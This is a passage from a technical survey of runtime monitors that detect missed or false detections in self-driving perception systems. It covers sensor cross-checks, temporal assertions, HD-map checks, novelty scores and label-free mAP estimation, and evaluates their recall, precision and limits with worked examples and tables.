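| 0.3 | 34 | 45 | 4 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 | 4 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 | 4 | 58 |

The four remaining objects were all vehicles largely hidden behind a closer one that the monitor had found. At a threshold of 0.3, PointPillars alone missed a cyclist in plain view. The false objects included overhanging branches, roadside plants and spray behind a car on a wet road.

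These are the best results of any monitor described so far, but the task was also easier because the monitor only had to mark one cell that touched the object, without finding its class or size. On its own, the monitor missed the same four objects and reported 59 false ones, so PointPillars did not help find obstacles in this test. Buerkle and colleagues chose the filter's thresholds by experiment, probably on the frames they tested on. Their false-alarm rate of under 2% is the share of reported objects that were false. They do not give the share of frames with a false alarm, which determines how often a car would brake unnecessarily.

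The method assumes that the laser scanner returns points from every relevant object. It did so for more than 99.8% of them in the Lyft data, but a dirty scanner or dense fog would remove the same points from the input to both the detector and the monitor. Buerkle and colleagues therefore recommend adding other kinds of sensor.

### A second sensor

A camera and a lidar fail for partly different reasons. Darkness hides a pedestrian from a camera but not from a lidar, while a distant traffic cone may return only a few laser points and still be visible in the camera image. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) compare the object lists from two such sensors. Their monitor computes a safety zone from the car's speed and steering angle and discards all objects outside it. It then matches the remaining objects by class,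 distance, width and height, and reports an inconsistency if any object has no match.

They tested it on a one-eighth-scale model car in three static scenes. The monitor reported an inconsistency when only the lidar channel detected a wooden figure inside the zone. It reported none when the figure stood outside the zone, or when both channels detected a traffic light. All three results were correct, but three scenes are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Both channels also used the YOLO Nano detector and took their distances from the same lidar camera, so they were not fully independent.

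In a follow-up, *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) moved the monitor to a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. They placed a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera's detector reported a truck, the lidar's detector reported no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. Stopping for a box is sensible, but the alarm didn't indicate whether the camera's detector had reported a truck that wasn't there or the lidar's detector had missed a real one. The design calls for a majority vote among several detectors, which isn't possible with only two that disagree.

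With three sensors, a monitor can infer that one is probably wrong if its list of obstacles differs from the other two and those two agree. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, turned this reasoning into a general method and tested it in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Apollo's camera, lidar and radar each produce a list of obstacles, and a fourth list combines them. For each of the six pairs of lists, three tests compare the number of obstacles, their positions and their classes. A statistical model then estimates from the 18 results which lists are faulty.

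The simplest rule, which raised an alarm whenever any test failed, was right 89% of the time about whether anything was wrong. Most methods had a precision above 90% and a recall above 80%. Identifying the faulty part was harder. The statistical model's overall accuracy was 93%, but it identified only 67% of the faults that were present. Its accuracy was higher because most possible faults are absent at any moment, and correctly leaving one out counts towards accuracy. These figures cover false, misplaced and misclassified objects as well as misses. The first test can also overlook faults because it only compares counts. If the camera misses a pedestrian and reports a false one elsewhere, the counts still match.

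### When both sensors miss

In one simulated scene, a deer crosses the road in front of the car. The radar detects it but the camera does not, so the alarm sounds 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needs only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then leaves the radar's field of view and enters the lidar's. The camera and the lidar both miss it, so their lists agree and the alarm stops until the deer returns to the radar's view. Over ten runs in varied light and weather, the first warning came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, without false alarms.

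Antonante and colleagues also calculated how many simultaneous faults their tests can identify with certainty. The tests can identify up to five if a test always fails when one of the lists it compares is faulty, up to three if a test may pass when everything it compares is faulty, and none under the weakest assumption they consider. The 2024 monitor of Aslam and colleagues reports two empty lists as consistent without further checks, so it raises no alarm for a joint miss that leaves both lists empty.

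The detector and the second source often miss the same object. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) reports running a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes and recording which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Both found 37.8%, only the camera found 8.6%, only the lidar found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. If the misses had been independent, both detectors would have missed only about 21%.

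Comparing the two lists can reveal a miss only if the other sensor found the object. The last two columns of the table, calculated from these counts, are therefore upper limits on the recall of any alarm based on this comparison.

| Distance | Both missed the object | Camera's misses that the lidar found | Lidar's misses that the camera found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 5.2% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 to 30 m | 19.7% | 54% | 36% |
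| 30 to 50 m | 35.2% | 43% | 18% |
| Over 50 m | 58.3% | 24% | 6% |
| All distances | 31.2% | 42% | 22% |

The camera adds little to the lidar at long range, where an early warning would help most. Both detectors missed 37% of pedestrians and 46% of bicycles, compared with 23% of cars. These results would change with other detectors or thresholds. Cao and colleagues dropped boxes that scored below 0.3 and counted a badly placed box as a miss. But the pattern counts against the idea that two sensors cover for each other, because distant or small objects are hard for both to detect.

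### Comparison over time

Antonante and colleagues note that a better test could have kept the alarm on for the deer, since an animal that was there a moment ago has probably not vanished. The same reasoning works with a single sensor. If a detector reports a car in three frames, loses it for two and then reports it again in the same area, it probably missed the car in between.

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, implemented this rule as a model assertion, a hand-written check on a model's inputs and outputs. Each of their assertions took fewer than 60 lines of code. The "flicker" assertion tracks each box from frame to frame and raises an alarm if an object disappears and returns within a set time. "Appear" flags objects that show up only briefly, and "agree" compares lidar boxes with camera boxes.

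People checked 50 randomly chosen alarms of each kind. The detector's output contained an error in 96% of the flicker alarms, 88% of the appear alarms and 98% of the agree alarms. These precisions are high for such simple programs, but the errors could include false boxes that blinked on and off, as well as missed detections. Some errors involved boxes with very high confidence scores, which a monitor based on low confidence would not have flagged. Kang and colleagues did not measure the alarms' recall, so the number of misses that the assertions failed to flag is unknown.

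The flicker assertion fires only after the detector finds the object again, which is too late to help the car, but developers can still use it to improve the detector. Kang and colleagues filled the gaps with boxes inferred from neighbouring frames and used 1,000 frames, most of them flagged for flicker, to retrain a detector for a night-time street camera. Its mAP rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without any human labels. *Temporal Coherence for Active Learning in Videos* (2019) describes a related method that tracks boxes forward and backward through recorded video to estimate what the detector missed in nearby frames.

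To warn while an object is still missing, a monitor has to judge whether the disappearance was plausible. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, divide the image into regions and record how labelled objects moved between them in the training data. Many cars leave at the edge of the picture, so a disappearance there raises no alarm. If a car disappears from the middle of the road and no labelled car ever did, the monitor reports an "abnormal lost object". On KITTI, this and their other checks filtered out problematic results with a success rate of 84%, at about 20 frames a second. The 84% also covers wrong classes and unlikely positions, so it doesn't show how well the monitor catches misses.

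The rule in *PerceMon* (2021) instead checks the previous frame. A confidently detected object that is away from the edge of the image must also have been detected in that frame. If it wasn't, the detector may have found it late. However, a child who steps out from behind a van breaks the same rule even if the detector made no error.

The timing of an alarm matters because driving software already tolerates short gaps in detection. In a case study in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle, and the tracker drops that vehicle only after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. Five more misses lead to a crash. A monitor that counted the misses could warn before the tracker dropped the vehicle, but it could start counting only after the detector had first found the vehicle.

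All these checks require the detector to find the object in at least some frames. If it misses a cyclist in every frame, there is no track to break, so the checks work best on brief gaps and fail on the longest misses. A test with animals near roads and buildings suggests that this limit is serious. *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019) combined YOLO with a tracker to fill gaps. Recall rose only slightly because the detector seldom found an animal once and then lost it for several frames. Precision fell significantly because the tracker also prolonged false detections.

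TRIM, the monitor from Yatbaz and colleagues, doesn't need an earlier box, but its extra frames brought only a small gain.

### A map of where the signs stand

A map can reveal a miss even if the detector has never found the object. Roßbach and Leuschel proposed this check for signs in a rail yard, and it would also be possible on roads for the many driverless cars that carry a high-definition map of signs and traffic lights. If the detector reports nothing where the map shows a sign, it may have missed the sign, but it's also possible that a lorry is hiding the sign, the car has misjudged its own position, or someone has removed the sign since the last survey.

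Such an alarm is right less often as the map ages and more of the signs it lists are removed. Suppose a map lists 10,000 signs, of which 20 are gone, and the detector misses 1% of the rest. The alarm then goes off for about 120 signs, of which about 100 are real misses, so its precision is 83%. If 300 signs are gone and the detector is unchanged, only about 97 of 397 alarms are real misses, and precision drops to 24%.

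Researchers who maintain maps also have to tell removed signs from missed ones, but they are looking for the removed signs, and a missed sign can lead to a false report of a change. *Diff-Net* (2021) compares the camera image with the map and labels each traffic light as correct, to be added or to be deleted. If it overlooks a light that is still there, it may mark that light for deletion. *Trust, but Verify* (2022) introduced the first public dataset of real map changes in cities, and describes the comparison as difficult even for people. Real changes are also rare, which makes accuracy a weak measure. *Automatic Map Update Using Dashcam Videos* (2021) reports an accuracy above 85% for changes to traffic signs, but if only one sign in a hundred had changed, a program that never reported a change would be 99% accurate.

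Repeated drives help separate the two explanations. The survey *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) notes that a single drive produces false changes because the car has only one set of views, and contrasts this with methods that combine several drives. If a lorry hid the sign on Monday, another car will probably detect it on Tuesday. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) uses simulation to study how the number of vehicles affects a shared map of signs when their detectors make errors. Adding vehicles helps less if they all run the same detector, because it may miss a sign half covered by a branch on every drive. The combined data would then wrongly indicate that the sign is gone.

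The safest response for the car is to obey the mapped sign until someone confirms its removal. At worst, the car then stops where it no longer has to. Developers who want to count misses need a person to look at the stored image. Neither response helps with signs that are too new to be on the map, such as a temporary stop sign at roadworks.

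## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar input instead of misses

To train an alarm on misses, developers need labelled images on which the detector has failed. Novelty detection, usually called out-of-distribution detection, needs no such images. Developers record how the network responds to its training images, and the monitor flags any new image that produces a different response. They assume that the detector is reliable on images like its training images and unreliable on others.

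### Scores for unfamiliarity

Researchers developed most novelty scores for classifiers. A classifier computes a raw score z_k for each class k, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The standard baseline takes the highest of these probabilities and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliar input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested it on a classifier for ten kinds of small photographs. The baseline separated ordinary images from unfamiliar scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. It separated right answers from wrong ones, which they treated as a related but different problem, with an AUROC of 0.93. But the score can fail badly. When given random noise, a classifier for handwritten digits assigned its top answer an average probability of 91%.

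Part of the trouble is that probabilities do not reflect the overall level of the logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 99.95%, and so do logits of 6, −2 and −3. The energy score keeps the level:

E = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The energy is −10.0 in the first case and −6.0 in the second, and a higher energy counts as less familiar. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) compared the two scores on six collections of unfamiliar images, using thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images. The threshold on the highest probability accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images on average, and the threshold on energy accepted 33%. *TriScore* (2026) describes a weakness of energy, which is that some classes get high logits almost regardless of the image. *CORE* (2026) points out that no score based on logits can flag an unfamiliar image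 that produces confident logits.

Distance scores use activations from a late layer instead. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales an image's list of activations h to length 1 and measures how far it lies from t_m, the scaled list of the m-th closest training image:

score = | h/|h| − t_m |

Suppose the new image's scaled activations are (0.6, 0.8) and the two closest training images lie at (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The distances are 0.28 and 0.89, so with m = 2 the score is 0.89.

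A range check records the lowest value a_i and the highest value b_i that each activation reached on the training images, and requires a_i ≤ h_i ≤ b_i for every i. *Outside the Box* (2019) replaces this single large box with several smaller ones around groups of similar training images, so that the gaps between groups also count as unfamiliar. One odd training image can still stretch a box. A Gaussian check is less sensitive to this because it uses each activation's mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i:

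μ_i − cσ_i ≤ h_i ≤ μ_i + cσ_i

With c close to 2, about 95% of the training values fall inside if they follow a normal distribution.

### A Gaussian check for the detector PolyYolo

*Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) applies the Gaussian check to PolyYolo, a detector trained on the German street images of Cityscapes. An earlier version of the check, for classifiers, kept a separate range for each class. The paper drops the separate ranges because a street image contains many objects at once, and a pedestrian affects only a small fraction of the neurons, the units that compute the activations.

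1. It computes the range of every neuron in one of the last hidden layers from 500 training images.
2. For a new image, it finds A, the share of neurons outside their range.
3. It compares A with the values for 100 calibration images, also from Cityscapes. The p-value is the share of calibration images whose A is at least as high.
4. It raises an alarm if the p-value is 5% or lower.

If 9% of the neurons are out of range in a new image, and only three of the calibration images reach 9%, the p-value is 3% and the alarm sounds.

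They tested the monitor on 100 images of each kind. The table shows how many it flagged, depending on the layer it used.

| Images | Last activation layer | Last normalization layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, unaltered | 3 | 6 |
| Mild random noise | 7 | 9 |
| Medium random noise | 91 | 92 |
| Strong random noise | 100 | 100 |
| Black and white specks | 100 | 100 |
| Weakest deliberate attack on the network | 65 | 61 |
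| KITTI | 100 | 100 |
| A2D2, a dataset from Audi | 100 | 100 |

The noise is barely visible to people, but in the example that Hashemi and colleagues show, PolyYolo detects nothing correctly at the medium and strong levels. The monitor therefore worked well when the detector had failed completely. Mild noise is more worrying because the monitor flagged these images hardly more often than unaltered ones. Hashemi and colleagues report that mild noise already causes a huge drop in detections, although PolyYolo still finds large objects.

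The KITTI images show the reverse problem. They also come from a car in a German city, and a detector may well find most of the objects in many of them. A monitor that raised an alarm on all 100 would be useless in a car with a different camera until someone refitted it. Hashemi and colleagues count these alarms as correct because the images come from another dataset. They did not check whether the monitor flagged the images in which PolyYolo had missed something, so the table does not show the monitor's recall for misses.

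That recall is probably low for single objects. About 5% of the neurons are out of range on an ordinary image. If a missed pedestrian affects 1% of the neurons and pushes all of them out of range, A rises only from 5% to 5.95%. A pedestrian whom the network processes as background may not change A at all.

### Why unfamiliar and missed are different

Detectors can handle some unfamiliar images well and still miss many objects in familiar ones. Mahin and colleagues tested YOLO11m in fog after it had been trained only on images from clear days, and its detection score did not fall. Zimmermann and colleagues found that YOLOv8, which was trained on COCO photographs, missed 36% of the people in new ones. Small and half-hidden people are common in such photographs, so their presence would not raise an image's novelty score.

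Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, turned this into a general argument. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and argue that a monitor should flag inputs outside that scope, whether or not they resemble the training data. Labels determine which inputs are in scope, but no definite boundary separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. For example, when they brightened photographs in successive steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, but nothing in the images determines at which step they become unfamiliar.

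Their experiments used image classifiers, not object detectors. They paired each of three datasets with nine kinds of unfamiliar images: three with new classes, three with changes such as blur or brightness, and three with deliberate attacks. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios. In each scenario, they simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flags every unfamiliar image and no ordinary one, and measured how many of the classifier's errors it caught.

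Even with new classes, where the classifier cannot be right, the median recall for errors was below 93%, because the classifier also made errors on ordinary images. Recall was even lower for altered images and attacks, and precision also fell because the classifier got many of those images right.

The accuracies above show how this happens. The classifier would make 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary photographs and 4,480 on 10,000 brightened to the level with 55.2% accuracy. A perfect novelty detector would flag all the brightened photographs and none of the others, so it would catch 88% of the errors with a precision of 45%. If only one photograph in ten were brightened, it would catch 44% of the errors. A car that spends most of its time in ordinary conditions is closer to this case.

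Guérin and colleagues also compared how well six real monitors, including the highest probability, energy and *Outside the Box*, detected novelty and errors. *Outside the Box* had the highest recall for errors but not for novelty, so a developer who chose a monitor by its novelty results could pick the wrong one. They also found that leaving out training images that the classifier gets wrong slightly improved the monitor, raising recall for errors from 75% to 77% with almost no change in precision.

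Real novelty detectors perform much worse than the perfect one in this argument. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that most of them measure whether activations are atypical or predictions unconfident, and that an unfamiliar image need not cause either. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues searched the test data of a large classification benchmark and collected 655 images that show none of its 1,000 classes. Whether the threshold was set to get 95% of the ordinary images right or 95% of the unfamiliar ones, every method they tried got at least 51% of the other group wrong.

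### Novelty scores as predictors of missed people

In their experiments with KGFP, a monitor that compares YOLOv8's activations with a second network's summary of the image, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested three novelty detectors directly on an object detector. All three used YOLOv8's activations to separate images with a missed person from images without one. KNN measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training image. GRAM checks whether the strength with which pairs of channels respond together falls within an expected range. ViM finds the main directions in which the activations of training images vary, and measures how much of a new image's activations lies outside them.

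| Monitor | AUROC, COCO photographs | AUROC, average of six unusual collections |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.525 | 0.524 |
| ViM | 0.533 | 0.662 |
| KNN | 0.543 | 0.689 |
| KGFP | 0.929 | 0.803 |

The novelty detectors did little better than guessing on ordinary photographs, as the argument of Guérin and colleagues would predict. Zimmermann and colleagues had even followed something like Guérin and colleagues' advice by fitting the detectors only on images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone.

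KGFP learned from tens of thousands of images marked as safe or unsafe and also had the second network, while the novelty detectors had no examples of failure. The gap between their scores is therefore not a fair measure of the two ideas. But regardless of how KGFP scored, an alarm with an AUROC of 0.54 is almost useless for finding missed people in familiar scenes.

On the unusual images, KNN and ViM improved while KGFP got worse. On two collections, sketches and handmade objects, KNN and ViM overtook KGFP in YOLOv8's recall for people, measured on the images each method accepted. For sketches, this recall was 34.1% with ViM, 32.7% with KNN and 29.5% with KGFP. For handmade objects, it was 38.5% with KNN and 37.0% with KGFP. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that unfamiliarity and failure tend to occur together in such extreme styles.

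These wins may be less meaningful than they appear, because a novelty detector could reject most sketches simply for being sketches, and rejections can raise this kind of recall. In rain, snow and fog, KNN scored highest of the three at 68.3%, below KGFP's 71.4%.

### Unfamiliar objects and false detections

Many studies apply novelty scores to each reported box instead of the whole image, to catch false detections rather than misses. For example, a detector that knows cows but not camels may report a camel as a cow. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied such errors by running YOLOv10 detectors on two sets of about 1,000 images that contained none of the classes the detectors knew, so every reported box was a false detection.

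They tried two remedies. The first is a filter that relabels a box as unfamiliar if its activations are too far from those of known objects. The second is further training on about 2,000 images of look-alike objects, which the detector learns to treat as background. The table shows how many false boxes remain for the detector trained on BDD100K.

| | Objects similar to known classes | Other images |
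|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 708 | 641 |
| With the filter | 297 | 290 |
| With further training | 145 | 136 |
| With both | 78 | 83 |

Together the remedies removed 88% of the false boxes. The extra training cost about one percentage point of mAP.

A miss is the opposite error, and neither remedy can reveal it. The filter only checks boxes the detector has reported, so it can't find an object the detector missed. It can also add misses. Developers usually set it to keep 95% of the boxes on ordinary images. If a detector finds 80 of 100 objects and the filter wrongly relabels 5% of those, recall falls to 76%. The further training makes the detector report fewer objects, which is right for a cow-shaped rock beside the road but not for a camel standing in it, because a wrong "cow" box would at least have made the planner slow down.

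Detectors often ignore unfamiliar objects. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) examined the benchmark that most studies of box-level novelty scores use. On one part of it, a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K produced no boxes in 59% of the images. The published AUROC values leave out those images, so objects the detector ignored do not lower a monitor's score. Montoya and colleagues also found that detectors locate unfamiliar objects less well the less they resemble the known classes, so box-level scores have the fewest chances to flag the objects that differ most from those classes.

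### The case for novelty detectors

The best argument for novelty detectors is that they need no examples of failure. Developers can fit one to the training images before the object detector is used on the road, while a trained alarm needs many labelled misses, and a good object detector produces few. A trained alarm may also learn to recognise only the kinds of miss it was trained on. The PolyYolo monitor flagged every image with black and white specks, although its developers had fitted it only to clean images. This ability could be useful if a failing camera produced a fault that nobody had thought to include in training.

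A novelty detector is therefore more plausible as a warning about the camera or the conditions than as an alarm for a missed pedestrian. Guérin and colleagues mention that a monitor could track the share of unfamiliar images over time to detect a drop in performance. If that share rose from 5% to 40% during one night, an operator would have good reason to inspect the camera or label some frames, even though no single alarm was reliable.

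## Experiments on estimating overall performance without labels

A growing share of unfamiliar images suggests that conditions have changed, but it doesn't measure how much worse the detector has become. Label-free performance estimation aims to measure this, usually by estimating mAP for a whole set of images. Researchers often give mAP in points out of 100, so an mAP of 0.30 is 30 points.

### From distorted images to an estimate

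Most of these methods follow Deng and Zheng's design for classifiers, which uses altered copies of labelled images to learn how a score computed without labels relates to accuracy. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted it to object detectors, including car detectors, in *Bounding Box Stability Against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization Across Environments*.

1. They take ten labelled datasets that show cars and draw 250 images from each.
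2. They make 50 distorted versions of each set of 250. Each version combines three random changes, such as sharpening, rotation or a shift in colour temperature. The labels carry over, so nobody has to label the new images.
3. They run the detector on all 500 sets. For each set, they compute the true mAP from the labels and a score that needs no labels.
4. They fit a straight line that predicts mAP from the score: estimated mAP = w₀ + w₁ × score.
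5. For new images, they compute the score and use the line to get the estimate.

If sets with a score of 0.70 have an mAP of 20 and sets with a score of 0.80 have an mAP of 30, new images with a score of 0.75 get an estimated mAP of 25.

To test the method, Yang and colleagues leave out one of the ten datasets, fit the line to the distorted versions of the other nine, and estimate the mAP on the undistorted tenth. They repeat this for every dataset. The design assumes that the score and mAP are related in the same way whether the images differ because of an artificial distortion or because of a new city, camera or time of day.

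### Predicting mAP from activations

Rahman and colleagues had already trained two networks to assess mAP from a detector's activations. The first, from 2020, uses the channel statistics that Yatbaz and colleagues later tested, and predicts only whether a single frame's mAP is below a cut-off. Rahman and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on 60% of the images from KITTI or BDD100K, trained the monitoring network on another 20%, and tested it on the rest.

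The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 when all the images came from one dataset. When both networks were trained on KITTI and tested on BDD100K, it was 0.83 to 0.86, but with the datasets swapped it was only 0.59 to 0.70. The monitor flagged 52% to 66% of the bad frames in a familiar dataset and 79% to 82% in an unfamiliar one. The paper gives no false-alarm rates, so the higher recall doesn't show that the monitor works better on unfamiliar data. In the setting with an AUROC of 0.59, the monitor flagged 81% of the bad frames. If its recall rises more and more slowly as false alarms increase, as is usual, it must also have flagged at least 64% of the good ones.

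The experiment also included a baseline that TRIM and KGFP lacked, a count of the detector's boxes. Rahman and colleagues expected crowded frames to have a low mAP, but on KITTI the opposite was true, and the count had an AUROC of 0.11 with the larger of two backbones. Flagging frames with few boxes instead would have reached 0.89, better than the trained monitor's 0.85. One likely reason is that a single miss greatly lowers the mAP of a frame with only one or two objects. On BDD100K the reversed count would have reached only about 0.64, so the monitor clearly learned more than the box count there.

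The second network, from 2021, evaluates the detector over windows of ten frames. For each frame, it averages every layer of the backbone over its channels, which leaves one grid per layer, and stacks the grids of the ten frames. Filters then pass information from the early layers to the later ones, and the network predicts which of five ranges the window's mAP falls in (0 to 20, 20 to 40, and so on). Rahman and colleagues always used different datasets for the detector, the monitor and the test, for example BDD100K for the detector, Waymo's driving data for the monitor and KITTI for the test.

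With Faster R-CNN, the monitor chose the wrong class for 18% to 35% of the windows, depending on the combination of datasets. A network that used only the last layer was wrong for 36% to 44%, and one that used the size, overlap and confidence of the detector's boxes was wrong for 39% to 59%. Most of the monitor's errors were probably small, since it was off by 0.18 to 0.35 classes on average. But the classes are so wide that the detector's mAP could fall from 39 points to 21 without changing class. Rahman and colleagues also removed every object less than 25 pixels wide or high from the data, so the mAP that the monitor learned to predict excludes small, distant pedestrians and vehicles, which detectors often miss.

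### Box stability

Yang and colleagues devised a score called box stability for their line. They run the detector on each image twice, once normally and once with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. They then pair the boxes from the two runs so that they overlap as much as possible, and average the overlap over all pairs and images. They assume that a box on a real, clearly visible car will stay in place when some activations are missing, while a doubtful box will shift.

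In the main test, with a RetinaNet detector, box stability estimated the mAP for vehicles with an average error of 2.25 points, compared with 4.46 for the best older method, average thresholded confidence. For pedestrians, box stability was barely better than the best confidence-based method, with an error of 3.29 points against 3.42. With a transformer backbone, average thresholded confidence estimated the vehicle mAP better, with an error of 3.44 points against 4.69 for box stability.

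Yang and colleagues also tested the score on single images and single boxes, but it correlated only weakly with accuracy. The estimates became fairly accurate with more than about 50 images. A fleet operator could therefore use the score to compare the detector's accuracy across streets or nights, but the score would not be reliable enough for a car to check its detections in the current frame.

### PCR: final boxes and the candidates behind them

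Prediction Consistency and Reliability (PCR) needs only one run of the detector. It compares each final box with the candidate boxes that overlapped it before the detector removed duplicates (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*).

The consistency score is about final boxes with low confidence. For each final box, PCR draws the smallest box that encloses all its candidates and computes

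consistency = ½ × (IoU + closeness)

closeness = 1 − (distance between the two centres) / (half the diagonal of the final box)

Suppose a final box is 40 by 40 pixels, and its candidates extend 20 pixels further to the right. The enclosing box is then 60 by 40 pixels, the IoU is 0.67, and the centres are 10 pixels apart. The closeness is 0.65, so the consistency is 0.66. PCR multiplies each final box's consistency by a weight, which is close to 1 for boxes with low confidence and close to 0 for the rest, and then averages the results over the image.

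High consistency goes with a low mAP here, contrary to what one might expect. Yoo and colleagues explain that when many candidates fall in the same place and all score low, the detector is probably responding repeatedly to something that is not an object.

The reliability score is about confident boxes:

reliability = (weight of the candidates behind confident final boxes) / (weight of the candidates behind all final boxes)

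High-scoring candidates have a weight near 1 and low-scoring ones a small minimum weight, such as 0.2. If one confident box has three high-scoring candidates and one doubtful box has two low-scoring ones, the reliability is 3 / 3.4, or 0.88. It goes with a high mAP. PCR averages both scores over all images in a set and combines them:

estimated mAP = w₀ + w₁ × consistency + w₂ × reliability

Yoo and colleagues compared PCR with five other scores, using four detectors and the same test on left-out datasets. They fitted each line twice, once on photo edits like those of Yang and colleagues and once on ten kinds of image damage, including noise, blur, fog, snow and heavy compression, each at five strengths. The table gives the average error in mAP points over both fits and all detectors.

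| Score | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction score | 7.74 | 7.43 |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 8.62 | 7.56 |
| Average confidence | 9.27 | 6.03 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 9.17 | 6.62 |
| Box stability | 6.94 | 6.22 |
| PCR | 4.61 | 3.57 |

PCR had the lowest error in 15 of the 16 combinations of detector, task and fit. The box stability figures come from a version that Yoo and colleagues rebuilt because they could not reproduce parts of the original experiments. The rebuilt version had an error of 3.11 points in the setting where Yang and colleagues had reported 2.25.

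When Yoo and colleagues extended the test to detectors for several classes, PCR's advantage over box stability nearly vanished. PCR was off by 7.75 points and box stability by 7.96. A driving system needs to detect several classes, so this result may be closer to practice than the single-class results.

### What the line learns from the distortions

The distortions themselves had a large effect that the averages don't show. Both fits used the same undistorted test photographs, so the scores were the same and only the fitted line changed.

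| Line fitted to | Box stability, vehicles | PCR, vehicles | Box stability, pedestrians | PCR, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo edits | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Image damage | 9.0 | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.3 |

In the most extreme case, RetinaNet had a true mAP of 40.5 for cars on Cityscapes. The box-stability estimate was off by 2 points with the line from photo edits and by 22 points with the line from image damage. Yoo and colleagues consider image damage the more realistic of the two, although it gave the worse estimates. It also covers a wider range of performance, from almost 0 to 40 points.

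Part of the reason is that the relation is not a straight line when the detector is close to failing. Leaving out the distorted sets with an mAP below 5 reduced PCR's error for vehicles, but only from 5.7 to 5.2 points. An operator most needs a warning when the detector is close to failing. On the hardest tenth of the images in each dataset, PCR was off by 13 points with the ordinary line and by 5.6 with a line fitted only to sets with an mAP below 5. But choosing the right line requires already knowing that the detector has nearly failed.

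An average error of four or five points is a weaker result than it first appears, as a comparison with guessing shows. On the ten undistorted datasets, the four detectors had true mAPs for cars between 25.5 and 44.4. Always guessing the average of the other nine datasets, without looking at the images, would have been off by 5.2 points. PCR beats this guess when its line is fitted to photo edits but not when it is fitted to image damage. Box stability, averaged over both fits, does not beat it. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, guessing would have been off by 5.0 points for vehicles and 5.8 for pedestrians, so their version of box stability was clearly better. Guessing is useless as a monitor because the guess never changes, and the scores would probably have a greater advantage over it if the test had included real conditions in which the detectors did much worse.

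### An error of 4 points when the warning level is 5 points away

Suppose a detector normally has an mAP of 30 and we need a warning when it falls to 25. If the mAP estimates are off by 4 points on average and their errors are normally distributed around zero, the standard deviation of the errors is about 5 points, as large as the fall. The table shows what happens at different warning levels.

| Warn when the estimate is below | False warnings while the mAP is 30 | Real falls to 25 that set off a warning |
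|---|---|---|
| 27.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 25 | 16% | 50% |
| 21.8 | 5% | 26% |

A method would need an average error of about 1.2 points to catch 95% of falls from 30 to 25 while keeping false warnings at 5%. None of the methods is that accurate. The windowed monitor of Rahman and colleagues could not detect this fall either, because 30 and 25 belong to the same class. Either kind of monitor would catch a fall from 30 to 10 much more easily.

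Collecting more images would not solve the problem. In the setting where Yoo and colleagues varied the number of test images, PCR's error stopped improving at around 150, so most of the remaining error is systematic for a given detector and dataset. If that error stays the same from night to night on one route, an operator could measure it once with a few hundred labelled images and subtract it from later estimates. Even without this correction, an estimate that is always 6 points too high would still fall by 5 points when the detector's true performance does. But these experiments compare estimates across datasets and do not follow one camera over time, so they don't show how well this would work.

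### Comparing two detectors

The Cumulative Consensus Score, which Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in the paper of that name, ranks two detectors on the same image without estimating their mAP. A ranking is enough for developers who want to know whether an update has made a detector better or worse. To compute the score, the researchers make nine versions of the image with slight changes in brightness, contrast, blur, noise or colour. These changes don't move the objects, so a good detector should put its boxes in the same places in every version. For each pair of versions, the researchers match the boxes that overlap with an IoU above 0.5 and average the IoU of the matched boxes. The score is the mean of these averages over all pairs.

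The theory behind it starts from an image with one object, which the detector finds in each version with probability p. The chance that two versions agree is

p² + (1 − p)²

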